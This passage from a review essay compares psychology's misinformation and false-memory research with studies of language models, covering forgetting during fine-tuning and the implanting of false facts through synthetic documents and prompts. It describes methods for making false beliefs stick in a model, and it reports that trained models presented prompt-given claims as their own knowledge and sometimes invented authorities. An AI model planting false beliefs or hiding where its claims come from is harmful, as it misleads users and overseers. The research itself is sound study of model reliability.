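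The first experiments have held up reasonably well. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated one of them online, using an accident filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from other witnesses. They found the effect again. It shrank but did not disappear when people chose from four answers and bet points on their confidence, so playing along with the experimenter explains only part of it.

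Wiechert and colleagues also reversed the order, putting the misleading version before the original, and the effect vanished. If people report false details just because those details are more active in memory, the order shouldn't have mattered much. They think this favours theories in which later information overwrites or blocks what came before, although they caution that the order itself could have produced the result. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis, attributes the effect to both changes in memory and strategies for answering the test.

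The human evidence therefore supports the view that misinformation really impairs memory in some people, probably a minority of those who give the false answer. It doesn't show that any memory has been erased.

### When a whole set of answers goes missing

In 1968 Leo Postman, Karen Stark and Janet Fraser offered another explanation, response-set suppression, for why people lose the old answers in A–B, A–C experiments. In their account, people who practise a second list get used to choosing from its answers and suppress all the answers from the first. "Regal" becomes hard to recall because it belongs to the first list, even if its link to "dax" is undamaged. The suppressed answers return once the interference stops, which is known as spontaneous recovery.

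Unlike ordinary unlearning, suppressing the whole set of old answers should leave intact a person's knowledge of which answer goes with which cue. Someone who can't produce "regal" should still be able to match it to "dax" when given a list of the old adjectives.

Researchers can run the equivalent of the modified test on a language model without changing the question. Suppose that training has taught a model to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The ratio between the probabilities of the true answer and a wrong answer that never appeared in training, such as 400°F, is:

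$$\frac{p_{350}}{p_{400}} = e^{\,z_{350} - z_{400}}$$

This ratio doesn't include the score of the false answer, 450°F, so it stays the same if training has only raised that score, however rarely the model says 350°F. If the ratio falls, training has weakened the true answer relative to an answer nobody taught. Researchers can read the probabilities directly, so they don't have to correct for lucky guesses.

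### A network that forgets and then remembers

Palit and colleagues ran essentially this test on thousands of facts at once. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people. Each person had six details, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers randomly split the possible answers for each detail into two halves, called red and blue here. One group had only red answers and the other only blue. They then fine-tuned the network on 500 new people, all with blue answers.

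Recall of the red facts fell from nearly perfect to 12%. But when the choice was restricted to red answers, the network still ranked the right one first for 86% of the facts. Guessing would have been right less than 2% of the time, since there were at least about 60 red answers. The network had retained most of the links between people and their red answers, but it usually ranked a blue answer higher.

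Recall of the red facts then partly returned as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly. When the new people had both red and blue answers, recall declined slowly in both groups, without a sudden collapse. Junhao Zheng and colleagues had introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in 2025 for lost performance that brief training on a few old examples can restore. Here the partial recovery happened without training on any old examples.

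To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a minimal model, an associative memory like the one Kaplan and colleagues used for invented cities, but with keys that have a part in common:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Every fact has the same $\mu$, while $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. Facts that the network looks up in similar ways, such as the hometowns of different people, would naturally have overlapping keys.

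At the start of fine-tuning, the network spreads its guesses about new people over red and blue answers. The right answers are all blue, so every new fact pushes its scores from red towards blue. The pushes towards a particular person's employer or birthplace differ from fact to fact and mostly cancel, but the push towards blue adds up. Because the keys overlap by about $\alpha$, the old facts move too:

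$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here $h_a$ is the network's internal state for old fact $a$, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error on the new facts. The formula is the same for every old fact, so their states shift together and keep their relative positions. The red facts become inaccessible because the shift favours blue answers. The blue facts are largely unaffected because the shift raises all the blue answers by roughly the same amount.

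The same reasoning fits the conjecture that random identifiers did little harm to facts about real cities because the new answers came from all over the world, so their effects through the shared part of the keys cancelled out.

### Why the old facts come back

The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, normalization shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. For example, if the shift is as long as that part and at right angles to it, the part shrinks to 71% of its former size.

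At first this helps the network learn. It is confidently wrong about the new people, so shrinking the parts of their states that point to wrong answers reduces the error. Later those parts point to the right answers, and the shift gets in their way. Training then reverses the shift for the new facts, and because the old facts share it, they return as well. Palit and colleagues describe the length $s$ of the shift with an equation:

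$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\, g_{\text{shared}} - s\, g_{\text{own}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the length of the part specific to each new fact, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The quantity $g_{\text{shared}}$ measures how strongly the direction of the shift favours the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions, and $g_{\text{own}}$ measures the same for the parts specific to each fact. The shift grows while $g_{\text{own}}$ is negative. Once the network's predictions are all blue, $g_{\text{shared}}$ is close to zero, so the shift shrinks when $g_{\text{own}}$ turns positive.

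All three conditions matter in the minimal model. If the keys share little structure, or if the new answers come from both halves, the old facts decline only gradually. Without normalization, they collapse and never recover.

The slow decline has a different cause. Each new fact also affects each old fact in a way that depends on how their keys happen to overlap. These effects accumulate, and nothing in the training reverses them. When the minimal model got a red fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact. Kaplan and colleagues describe the same kind of harm through similarity.

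In the minimal model, the blue facts are gradually lost because learning the new facts also changes the output weights for blue answers. These weights changed by more than 60%, compared with about 10% for the red answers. The transformer doesn't fit this division between hidden red facts and lost blue ones. Its recall of the blue facts stayed mostly intact, while its recall of the red facts had fallen to 29% by the end, after a partial recovery. So a fact can suffer lasting damage even if its answer is unlike the new ones.

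Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the average change in scores from every red fact. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When they also varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the lowest point moved from step 34 to step 100, but the network had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, it had learned 89% of them before the old facts began to return, so recovery does not start at a fixed accuracy.

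Preventing the collapse is not enough to preserve the old facts. When the researchers blocked the shared direction throughout training in the minimal model, the collapse disappeared, but recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, versus 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

### Removing one direction from a language model

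Because the invented biographies were designed to produce the effect, Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open language model with about a billion weights, and tracked 422 facts that it already got right. They chose new facts whose answers began with different tokens from the old answers. In one run, the new facts were the randomly assigned employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages of invented people. In another, they were the manufacturers of real products, which the model could not name before fine-tuning.

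The researchers then edited the model at various points in training. The change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning can be split into a sum of simple components, each acting along a single direction. They removed the largest component from the change in each of 112 matrices because they expected it to carry most of the common shift. The table shows recall with and without this edit. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts.

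| New facts | Training step | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, edited | New facts, unedited | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size did not help recover the old facts, so the benefit did not come simply from making the update smaller. But the edit also removed much of what the model had just learned, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier point in training, when it had learned less about the new facts and forgotten less about the old ones.

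To rule this out, the researchers compared each edited model with the unedited model from the point in training when it first reached the same accuracy on the new facts. For real products, at 21% accuracy, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 81%. At 34% accuracy they recalled 88% and 73%, and at 66% accuracy they recalled 79% and 72%. The edit therefore recovered old knowledge that was still in the weights but that stopping training earlier would not have preserved.

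The old facts recovered without an edit only when the new facts were about invented people. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car's model is to its maker. The common shift therefore stays useful for predicting the new answers, and training never reverses it. If they are right, recovery may be uncommon in practice, because most real training data contain such regularities. However, they tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

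### An earlier collapse with a different explanation

*How do language models learn facts?* had already reported a collapse within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people. Zucchet and his colleagues first suspected the attention layers, because new names might change which parts of the text the network used and keep it from finding facts it still stored. But the attention patterns changed very little, and a much simpler network without attention layers reproduced the main results. They concluded that training had damaged the associations stored in the feed-forward layers.

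Replaying old biographies reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on people already in the network's training data caused no such drop, and it raised accuracy from about 50% to nearly 70% for people who had appeared there only rarely.

In both studies, the collapse comes mainly from a change in what the network retrieves about a person, and much less from a change in which tokens it attends to. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, the attention weights that determine what information to pass on accounted for 84% of the common shift, and those that determine which tokens to attend to accounted for 11%. That network had no feed-forward layers, so the collapse can happen without damage to such layers. When the researchers added feed-forward layers, these accounted for about half of the shift.

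The papers disagree more about whether the old knowledge is gone. Zucchet and his colleagues write that early fine-tuning erases much of it, although their appendix notes that some survives and that performance on old data sometimes improved again without replay. They did not test whether the right answers still ranked highly within a restricted set of candidates, so some of the knowledge they describe as erased may only have become inaccessible.

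But the common shift may not explain the collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments either. They don't describe splitting the possible answers between old and new people, so both groups presumably had the same range of employers and birthplaces. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, sharing the same range produced only gradual forgetting. Zucchet's network had learned about 64,000 people, compared with 4,000 in Palit's, which might have left smaller margins for each fact. Repeating the restricted ranking test on Zucchet's network would help to settle whether the common shift explains the collapse.

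### What counts as corruption

Response-set suppression and the common shift produce very similar behavior. In both, a whole group of answers becomes unavailable while the links between cues and answers within the group survive. However, people recover after the interfering practice stops, or when they get a better cue. A network's weights don't change while it is idle, and in these experiments the old facts came back only because the interfering training continued. A developer who stops fine-tuning when recall of the old facts is lowest would leave them hidden indefinitely.

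Better cues can help models too. Palit and colleagues cite work by Suhas Kotha and others in which a different prompt restored lost capabilities. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model that fails every question about a fact may still give the fact a raised probability. Such evidence is a reason to say "lost access" instead of "erased", but it doesn't improve the model's answers.

For this reason, a hidden belief should count as corrupted if the model no longer asserts it or relies on it across different questions. A witness who confidently reports a yield sign misleads the court even if a memory of the stop sign survives. The red facts met this standard at their lowest point. The test put each fact in several phrasings that training had not used for that fact, and the network usually failed. If the red facts had fully recovered by the end of training, the finished model's beliefs would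 not count as corrupted.

A wrong answer to one type of question isn't enough to show that a model has lost a belief, because it may reflect only a bias towards YES or the format of the question. Once the loss shows up across several types of question, whether the belief is hidden or erased matters mostly for repair. A hidden belief may need only a different prompt or a small edit to the weights, whereas an erased one has to be taught again.

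## Errors in stories: whether prior knowledge protects a belief

The students who misremembered the stop sign had seen it in a single slide. Most of a language model's knowledge is more like a person's general knowledge, which builds up over years of encountering the same facts. Such knowledge might withstand a false sentence much better than the memory of one slide does. Psychologists have tested this by planting errors in short stories.

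### Franklin and the light bulb

Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked people general-knowledge questions, such as who invented the light bulb. Two weeks later, the same people read stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented it, and then took another general-knowledge test. They gave some of the stories' wrong answers to questions they had earlier answered correctly, including some they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was the same size for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

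The effect in that last result is the increase in wrong answers that a story causes, so two groups can show equal effects and still differ in how many right answers they give afterwards. Suppose a story raises the rate of answering "Franklin" from 5% to 25%, both among people who already knew the answer was Edison and among people who didn't. Those who knew will still mostly say "Edison", and most of the others won't know the right answer. Prior knowledge then predicts fairly well who is right after reading, but not how much the story increases wrong answers.

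One wrong answer in a quiz also doesn't show that someone believes it. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, asked 29 students 64 questions, and whenever a student was right, the computer displayed a plausible wrong answer in red for them to memorise. When the researchers later asked for the correct answers, students gave them for 60% of the questions they had originally got right. In a second experiment, students were told immediately that the red answer was false, and the figure was 85%. In the first experiment, students were more likely to return to the right answer if they had been confident in it at the start.

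Confidence protected people in this experiment but not in the story experiment. This is probably because these students typed their own answer just before they saw the false one, which made the contradiction easy to notice. Someone reading a story about Franklin may never think of Edison, and so may miss the contradiction.

Psychologists call this failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect". When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Fazio reports in The Conversation that 80% of people in the original study missed the error, even though the researchers had warned them that some questions would contain errors. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that answering such questions can also leave the error in memory, and that prior knowledge doesn't prevent this.

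### Why warnings fail

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried to make readers more careful. Warning students about errors did not reduce how often they later repeated them. Simpler stories, written for 11- or 12-year-olds, did not help either, though they should have left readers more attention for checking. Having readers press a key every time they noticed an error reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it. According to Fazio, readers who checked sentence by sentence caught about 30% of the errors, though they knew enough to catch at least 70%.

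*Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* reports that people repeated more of the errors when Fazio and Marsh slowed the stories down. Printing the critical information in red also backfired. Both changes seem to have helped people learn the sentence without making them check it.

Refreshing a correct fact before reading the stories can protect it, depending on how people refresh it. In 2014, Mullet and colleagues had some people read the questions with their correct answers, either a few minutes or a week before the stories. Reading them a few minutes before reduced the errors people later repeated. Recalling the answers from memory did not, and *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* suggests that recall might even help people learn the misinformation.

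Recall does seem to help when people use it to correct the text. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, had students read a 19-page story in which characters discussed claims such as "seat belts do not save lives". Students made about twice as many mistakes in judging related statements after reading false claims as after reading true ones. They made substantially fewer when the researchers asked them to correct the errors as they read. Comparing the false sentence with the right answer therefore matters more than having the answer in memory, or even having recalled it recently.

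### Saturn, but not Pluto

Some errors are too blatant for readers to believe. In Fazio's example, people are more likely to answer "Saturn" when a quiz asks for the largest planet if they have read that in a story, but they don't come to believe it's Pluto after reading that in a story. They hold the correct belief, that it's Jupiter, equally firmly in both cases, so the difference comes from the falsehood.

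In *Believing Things That Are Not True*, Marsh and Yang (2017) cite Hinze and colleagues (2014), who found that people tolerated errors less the further those errors were from the truth. Marsh and Yang explain this by partial matching, in which people accept a statement if it is close enough to what they know. Ordinary speech is full of slips, so conversation would be difficult if listeners stopped at every one.

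Readers do notice some falsehoods without trying. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) describes experiments in which people read a sentence word by word and judged only whether its last word was spelled correctly. When they could easily recall the relevant knowledge, they were slower to say "yes" if the sentence was false. According to one theory the paper discusses, people then process information that seems implausible less, and are less likely to build it into their understanding of the text.

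These findings yield two predictions for fine-tuned models:

1. A model's knowledge of the right answer gives it little protection against a plausible falsehood.
2. A model rejects a falsehood that clashes with much of what it knows, or holds it only weakly.

They differ because the first concerns how well the model knows the truth and the second how well the falsehood fits with everything else the model knows. If only the strength of the true belief mattered, "Saturn" and "Pluto" would do equal harm to the belief about Jupiter.

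Rapp and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect even people to reject false claims completely. Students in a survey had picked the correct version of each claim 92% of the time on average, so false claims like the one about seat belts were fairly easy to spot. But the story's characters discussed each one for up to six short paragraphs, which can make a claim seem more reasonable than a single sentence would.

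There is also reason to doubt that the second prediction carries over to models. People may process implausible sentences less thoroughly than plausible ones, whereas training a model on an implausible sentence produces a larger update. If models are still less likely to adopt implausible claims, the reason must be different from the one in people.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues tested both predictions, although they didn't present their experiments in those terms. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They sorted the facts into four classes by how hard each should be to implant.

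For each fact, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the description has to specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. A language model then planned types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, wrote documents of each type, and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They began each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which Llama wasn't trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, Llama tended to bring up the false fact in answers to unrelated questions.

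They made three kinds of request to test whether the model used the false fact. For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, they asked for a practical product, such as code for a smart oven. They also asked about a direct consequence, such as safety rules in a bakery kitchen, and for a rough estimate that depended indirectly on the fact, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response was more consistent with the false fact or the true one.

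They then challenged the belief by telling the model it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and having a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

Finally, they examined the model's internal activations. A truth probe trained on general knowledge tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model. They trained a probe to separate true from false on all but one of the facts, then tested it on the one left out. The table combines the results.

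| Class of false fact | Example | Use in practical tasks | Under pressure | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | High | Mostly held | Detected none |
| Event before the model's knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | High | Mostly held | Detected 2 of 5 |
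| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | High | Mostly held | Detected all |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Lower | Often gave way | Detected all |

The first class is weak evidence about whether knowledge protects a belief, because the model had no prior belief about those events. Its answers often fitted the false versions even before fine-tuning. The next two classes are better evidence for the first prediction. Llama's training data contradicted the claim about Dustin Johnson, and its wider knowledge contradicted the claim about Roman concrete, yet the model came to use and defend such claims.

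The egregious facts partly support the second prediction. Training was less successful with them, but it often produced a belief that showed up in some tests and not in others, whereas people seem to reject the error about Pluto outright. The strict probe is weaker evidence, since it also detected subtle errors that the model defended in conversation. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and suspect the probe was partly detecting traces of that wording.

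Telling the model that it had learned something false lowered its belief only slightly. The researchers also implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to 1,200 tokens. No method of doing this consistently reduced belief in the false facts. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

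This resembles the failure of warnings and slow stories in people. However, readers in the slow-story experiment had extra time while they were learning the error, and Qwen had it afterwards. The comparison with warnings is closer, because Rapp and colleagues report that warning readers after the story also fails.

Larger models were no better protected. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose with size. This fits the first prediction, since larger models generally know more, but larger models may also learn more from the same documents.

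### Predicting which falsehoods take hold

The four classes are rough, so Slocum and colleagues also looked for a number that would predict success before training. They first asked the untrained model to rate each false fact from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), but these ratings predicted the results only weakly. They then gave it multiple-choice questions that offered the true answer and the false one. The probability the model gave to the false option was a better predictor, explaining nearly 60% of the variation across the 24 facts on most tests.

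For a question with two options, this measure is closely related to the margin in the forgetting rule:

$$q = \frac{p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{false}} + p_{\text{true}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}} \qquad\qquad m = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $q$ is the false option's share of the probability, and $m$ is the true answer's lead over this particular falsehood. A lead of 2 gives the falsehood a share of 12%, and a lead of 6 gives it 0.25%. A model could give Jupiter a high probability of being the largest planet and still give Saturn a much higher probability than Pluto, so $q$ would differ greatly between the two falsehoods.

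The 60% probably overstates how much plausibility helps training. Slocum and colleagues predicted how strongly the model believed each fact after training, not how much training had changed that belief. Some of the most plausible facts scored high before any training, so they would have raised the correlation even if the documents had had no effect. Predicting the change, or leaving out the class of events the model knew nothing about, would be more informative.

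The classes also don't separate the strength of the true belief from the implausibility of the false one. The inverse square law appears far more often in a model's training data than Dustin Johnson's career does, and an inverse cube law also conflicts with much more of what the model has learned. Either difference could explain why the belief about gravity was harder to replace. Unlike the example of the two planets, none of these comparisons pairs the same true belief with two falsehoods that differ in plausibility.

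### Consistency matters more than credibility

People have some defence against errors from an unreliable source, but it doesn't last. Marsh and Yang describe a 1998 study by Underwood and Pezdek in which eyewitnesses generally rejected misinformation from a source such as a child when tested immediately, but became more suggestible as time passed. The usual explanation is that people forget where a claim came from sooner than they forget the claim.

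Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models may learn during training to give more weight to documents that look reliable. If so, the same false claim should do more harm in a document that looks like a textbook than in one that looks like gossip.

Slocum and colleagues found little sign of this. They rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and credible, invented but believable, or absent. None of these changes affected how well the model learned the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the belief on some tests, most clearly on one in which the model had to compare technical descriptions. That may have more to do with how closely the documents matched the test than with authority, and the rewriting also made the documents more generic.

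Belief also depended on how the documents were written. The researchers started with documents that contradicted the intended story, mentioned the false fact only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of being machine-written, such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly led to much stronger belief, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

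Increasing the number of different prompts used to generate the documents had a narrower effect. With the total held at 40,000 documents, it barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but made the model much better at using the false fact in other contexts. Varied examples had the same benefit for the invented facts taught to Qwen3.

The two findings about credibility may not conflict. All the documents for a given fact supported the same claim, and the researchers changed their credibility together, so the new training data never set a reliable document against an unreliable one. A preference for reliable sources would be easier to detect if some documents gave 350°F and others gave 450°F, and only one group looked trustworthy. Until someone tests that with realistic documents, it is safer to assume that a source's looking unreliable does little to protect a model's beliefs.

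### A false fact in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every false fact. They generated about ten thousand false facts, with a few hundred documents for each, and trained Qwen3-8B on the documents. Each document followed a tag in the prompt that stated its fact. They then put facts that the model had never seen in training in the tag, and used the model as an ordinary chat model.

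A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on ten thousand. Much of the rise probably reflects a change in how the model treats the source. On the other tests, the original model often went along with the false fact but nearly always said where it had found it. After training, the model presented such facts as its own knowledge and sometimes invented authorities to support them. Witnesses make a similar mistake when they report having seen a detail that they remember reading.

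These beliefs were weaker than those implanted by training on a single fact. The model abandoned them more often when a user questioned the answer and then said that authoritative sources contradicted it, or when a question assumed the true fact. Beliefs in egregious facts were again relatively weak, as the second prediction implies. But so were beliefs about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which Slocum and colleagues had found the easiest to implant. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model knows nothing else about these events, so it attributes the claim to the prompt. A claim is easy to accept when it conflicts with nothing the model knows, but if its source is still visible, the model has no other knowledge to mistake it for.

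The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the model to stop mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores further, but the training rewarded almost exactly what the tests measured, so the higher scores are poor evidence of deeper belief.

### Forty-three biomedical codes

These false facts all contradict target beliefs, but training on a false fact can also damage bystander beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether entities were real or fictional, using real ones, famous fictional ones like Hogwarts, and ones the researchers had made up. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real entities from made-up ones. Their scores on three standard tests of ability didn't change noticeably, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the damage.

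Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, looked at individual bystander facts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, each paired with its code ("nucleus" is GO:0005634). They kept another 400 pairs out of training. Before fine-tuning, the model already knew 22 of the training pairs and 21 of the others.

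The researchers tested the model after each of 20 passes through the data, and recorded the first time it got each of these 43 pairs wrong. It got 24 of them wrong at least once. To find out which pairs were at risk, they used a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something lasts:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

The hazard $h(t)$ is the rate at which pairs that are still correct go wrong at pass $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate. Each $x$ is a property of the pair, such as whether training included the pair. The property's hazard ratio, $e^{\beta}$, is the factor by which it multiplies the hazard, so a ratio below 1 means the property protects the pair.

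| Property of the pair | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Latent knowledge before training | 0.86 | 0.16 to 4.65 |
| Frequency of the code in biomedical articles | 0.33 | 0.10 to 1.16 |
| Frequency of the term in biomedical articles | 1.04 | 0.60 to 1.80 |
| Number of gene or protein annotations | 0.62 | 0.27 to 1.42 |

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi describe the trained pairs as 90% less likely to degrade, but the 90% is a reduction in the rate of loss, averaged over training. If 90% of the untrained pairs had degraded by the end, a constant rate ratio of 0.10 would imply that 21% of the trained pairs had too. The protection is still large, and it agrees with the older finding that mixing known material into training preserves that material.

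Neither latent knowledge nor any measure of popularity significantly predicted loss, but with only 24 losses to divide among five properties, the study could have detected only very large effects. The confidence interval for latent knowledge runs from a sixfold reduction in risk to nearly a fivefold increase, so latent knowledge could either protect a fact or put it at greater risk. The result is therefore little evidence against the associative-memory account, in which a larger margin protects a fact. The estimate for code frequency suggests protection, with the risk falling by about two thirds for each standard deviation increase.

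Latent knowledge is also a poor measure of the margin among facts the model already gets right. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi say a model has latent knowledge if the right code appears in at least one of 50 random samples. A code that is already the model's top answer will usually pass that test, whether its lead over the next code is large or small. The measure works better for facts the model doesn't yet produce. In a separate experiment with terms for medical symptoms and signs, the model learned codes with latent knowledge after 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the others.

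Counting a pair as lost the first time the model gets it wrong also includes temporary losses. In Palit and colleagues' study, knowledge of the facts collapsed and then partly recovered, and the same may have happened with some of these codes. Of the 379 untrained pairs that the model originally got wrong, 22 became correct at some point during the same 20 passes, nearly all of them pairs for which it had latent knowledge. Such gains could have kept overall accuracy on the untrained pairs about level while the model lost most of those it had known.

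### Three meanings of a strong belief

Researchers who ask whether strong beliefs resist damage can mean at least three things by "strong": the training text stated the belief often, the model gives it a much higher probability than any alternative, or many other beliefs support it. These usually occur together, but not always. A model may never have read that a particular village in Peru lies south of the equator, yet what it knows about Peru fully supports this. It may be sure of the code for "nucleus" because it has read the code many times, although no other belief would have to change if the code were different.

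For a target belief, the evidence favours measuring confidence in the truth against the particular falsehood, as the multiple-choice measure does. Overall confidence in the truth is less useful, since the most confident people in the story experiment still picked up errors. Support from other beliefs probably explains part of the model's preference for the truth over an egregious falsehood. It would also explain why consistent documents work so well, because they give the false claim its own support. But no one has varied support while holding the probabilities fixed, and the model's plausibility ratings, which might have reflected such support, predicted little. The effect of frequency is untested here, because Slocum and colleagues did not measure how often each true fact appeared in Llama's original training data.

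Rehearsal during fine-tuning protects a bystander belief most in these experiments. Confidence before training ranks second, mainly because Kaplan and colleagues' models lost more of their "maybe known" facts than of their "highly known" ones, in a sample much larger than 43. The biomedical codes can't show whether support from other knowledge helps, because they are nearly arbitrary and a model that loses one has little else to work it out from.

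## Repeated falsehoods and later corrections

The people who credited Franklin with the light bulb had read that error in a single story. Fine-tuning data can contain the same false claim thousands of times, and a developer who notices the damage may then train the model on the truth. Psychologists have found that, in people, repetition makes a claim seem truer and a later correction often fails to remove the claim's influence.

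### Why familiar statements seem true

In a typical experiment, people read statements and rate something other than their truth, such as how interesting they are. Later they judge the truth of these statements mixed with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the difference at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for the larger effects that small studies tend to report. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 64% of new ones.

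The usual explanation is fluency. A sentence is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition made claims such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" seem truer even to people who knew they were false. Researchers had long assumed that people rely on fluency only when they don't know the answer.

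They explained this with a model in which fluency can settle the matter before knowledge comes into play. Let $F$ be the chance that a person relies on fluency, $K$ the chance that they retrieve the relevant knowledge, and $G$ the chance that they say "true" when guessing. The two candidate models give different chances of calling a false statement true:

$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G \qquad\qquad P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,[\,F + (1-F)\,G\,]$$

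Suppose $K$ is 0.9, $G$ is 0.5, and repetition raises $F$ from 0.2 to 0.4. If fluency comes first, the chance of accepting the falsehood rises from 24% to 43%. If knowledge comes first, it rises only from 6% to 7%. Claims that people firmly know to be false are therefore the best test of which comes first.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues' data favoured the fluency-first model, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. A modified knowledge-first model fitted the existing data about as well, and did better in two new experiments with 324 people that were designed to distinguish the models. It is fairly well established that knowledge protects people only partly against repeated falsehoods, but much less clear that fluency overrides knowledge.

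The effect also levels off quickly. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times each, on topics such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. A week later, 57 people rated how true each statement was on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times shown | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

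Half of the total gain came from a single showing, and there was no significant gain after nine showings. Hassan and Barber call the curve logarithmic because a logarithm fits better than a straight line, but the ratings flatten even faster than a logarithm would. All the statements were true and most were unfamiliar, so the experiment shows how repetition builds a belief when little that people already believe conflicts with it, but not how many repetitions it takes to overturn an existing belief.

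The nearest equivalent of fluency in a language model might be a statement repeated in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports 336,000 ratings from four models that saw some statements repeatedly in a simulated social media feed. Only Gemma 3, in a version with 4 billion weights, showed a genuine illusory truth effect. Repetition didn't change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, and the other two models showed different patterns. If repetition in training corrupts beliefs, fluency probably isn't the cause.

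### The fire in the warehouse

In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert asked people to read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report implied that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later one said there had been no such materials. People who remembered the correction still used the paint and cylinders to answer questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

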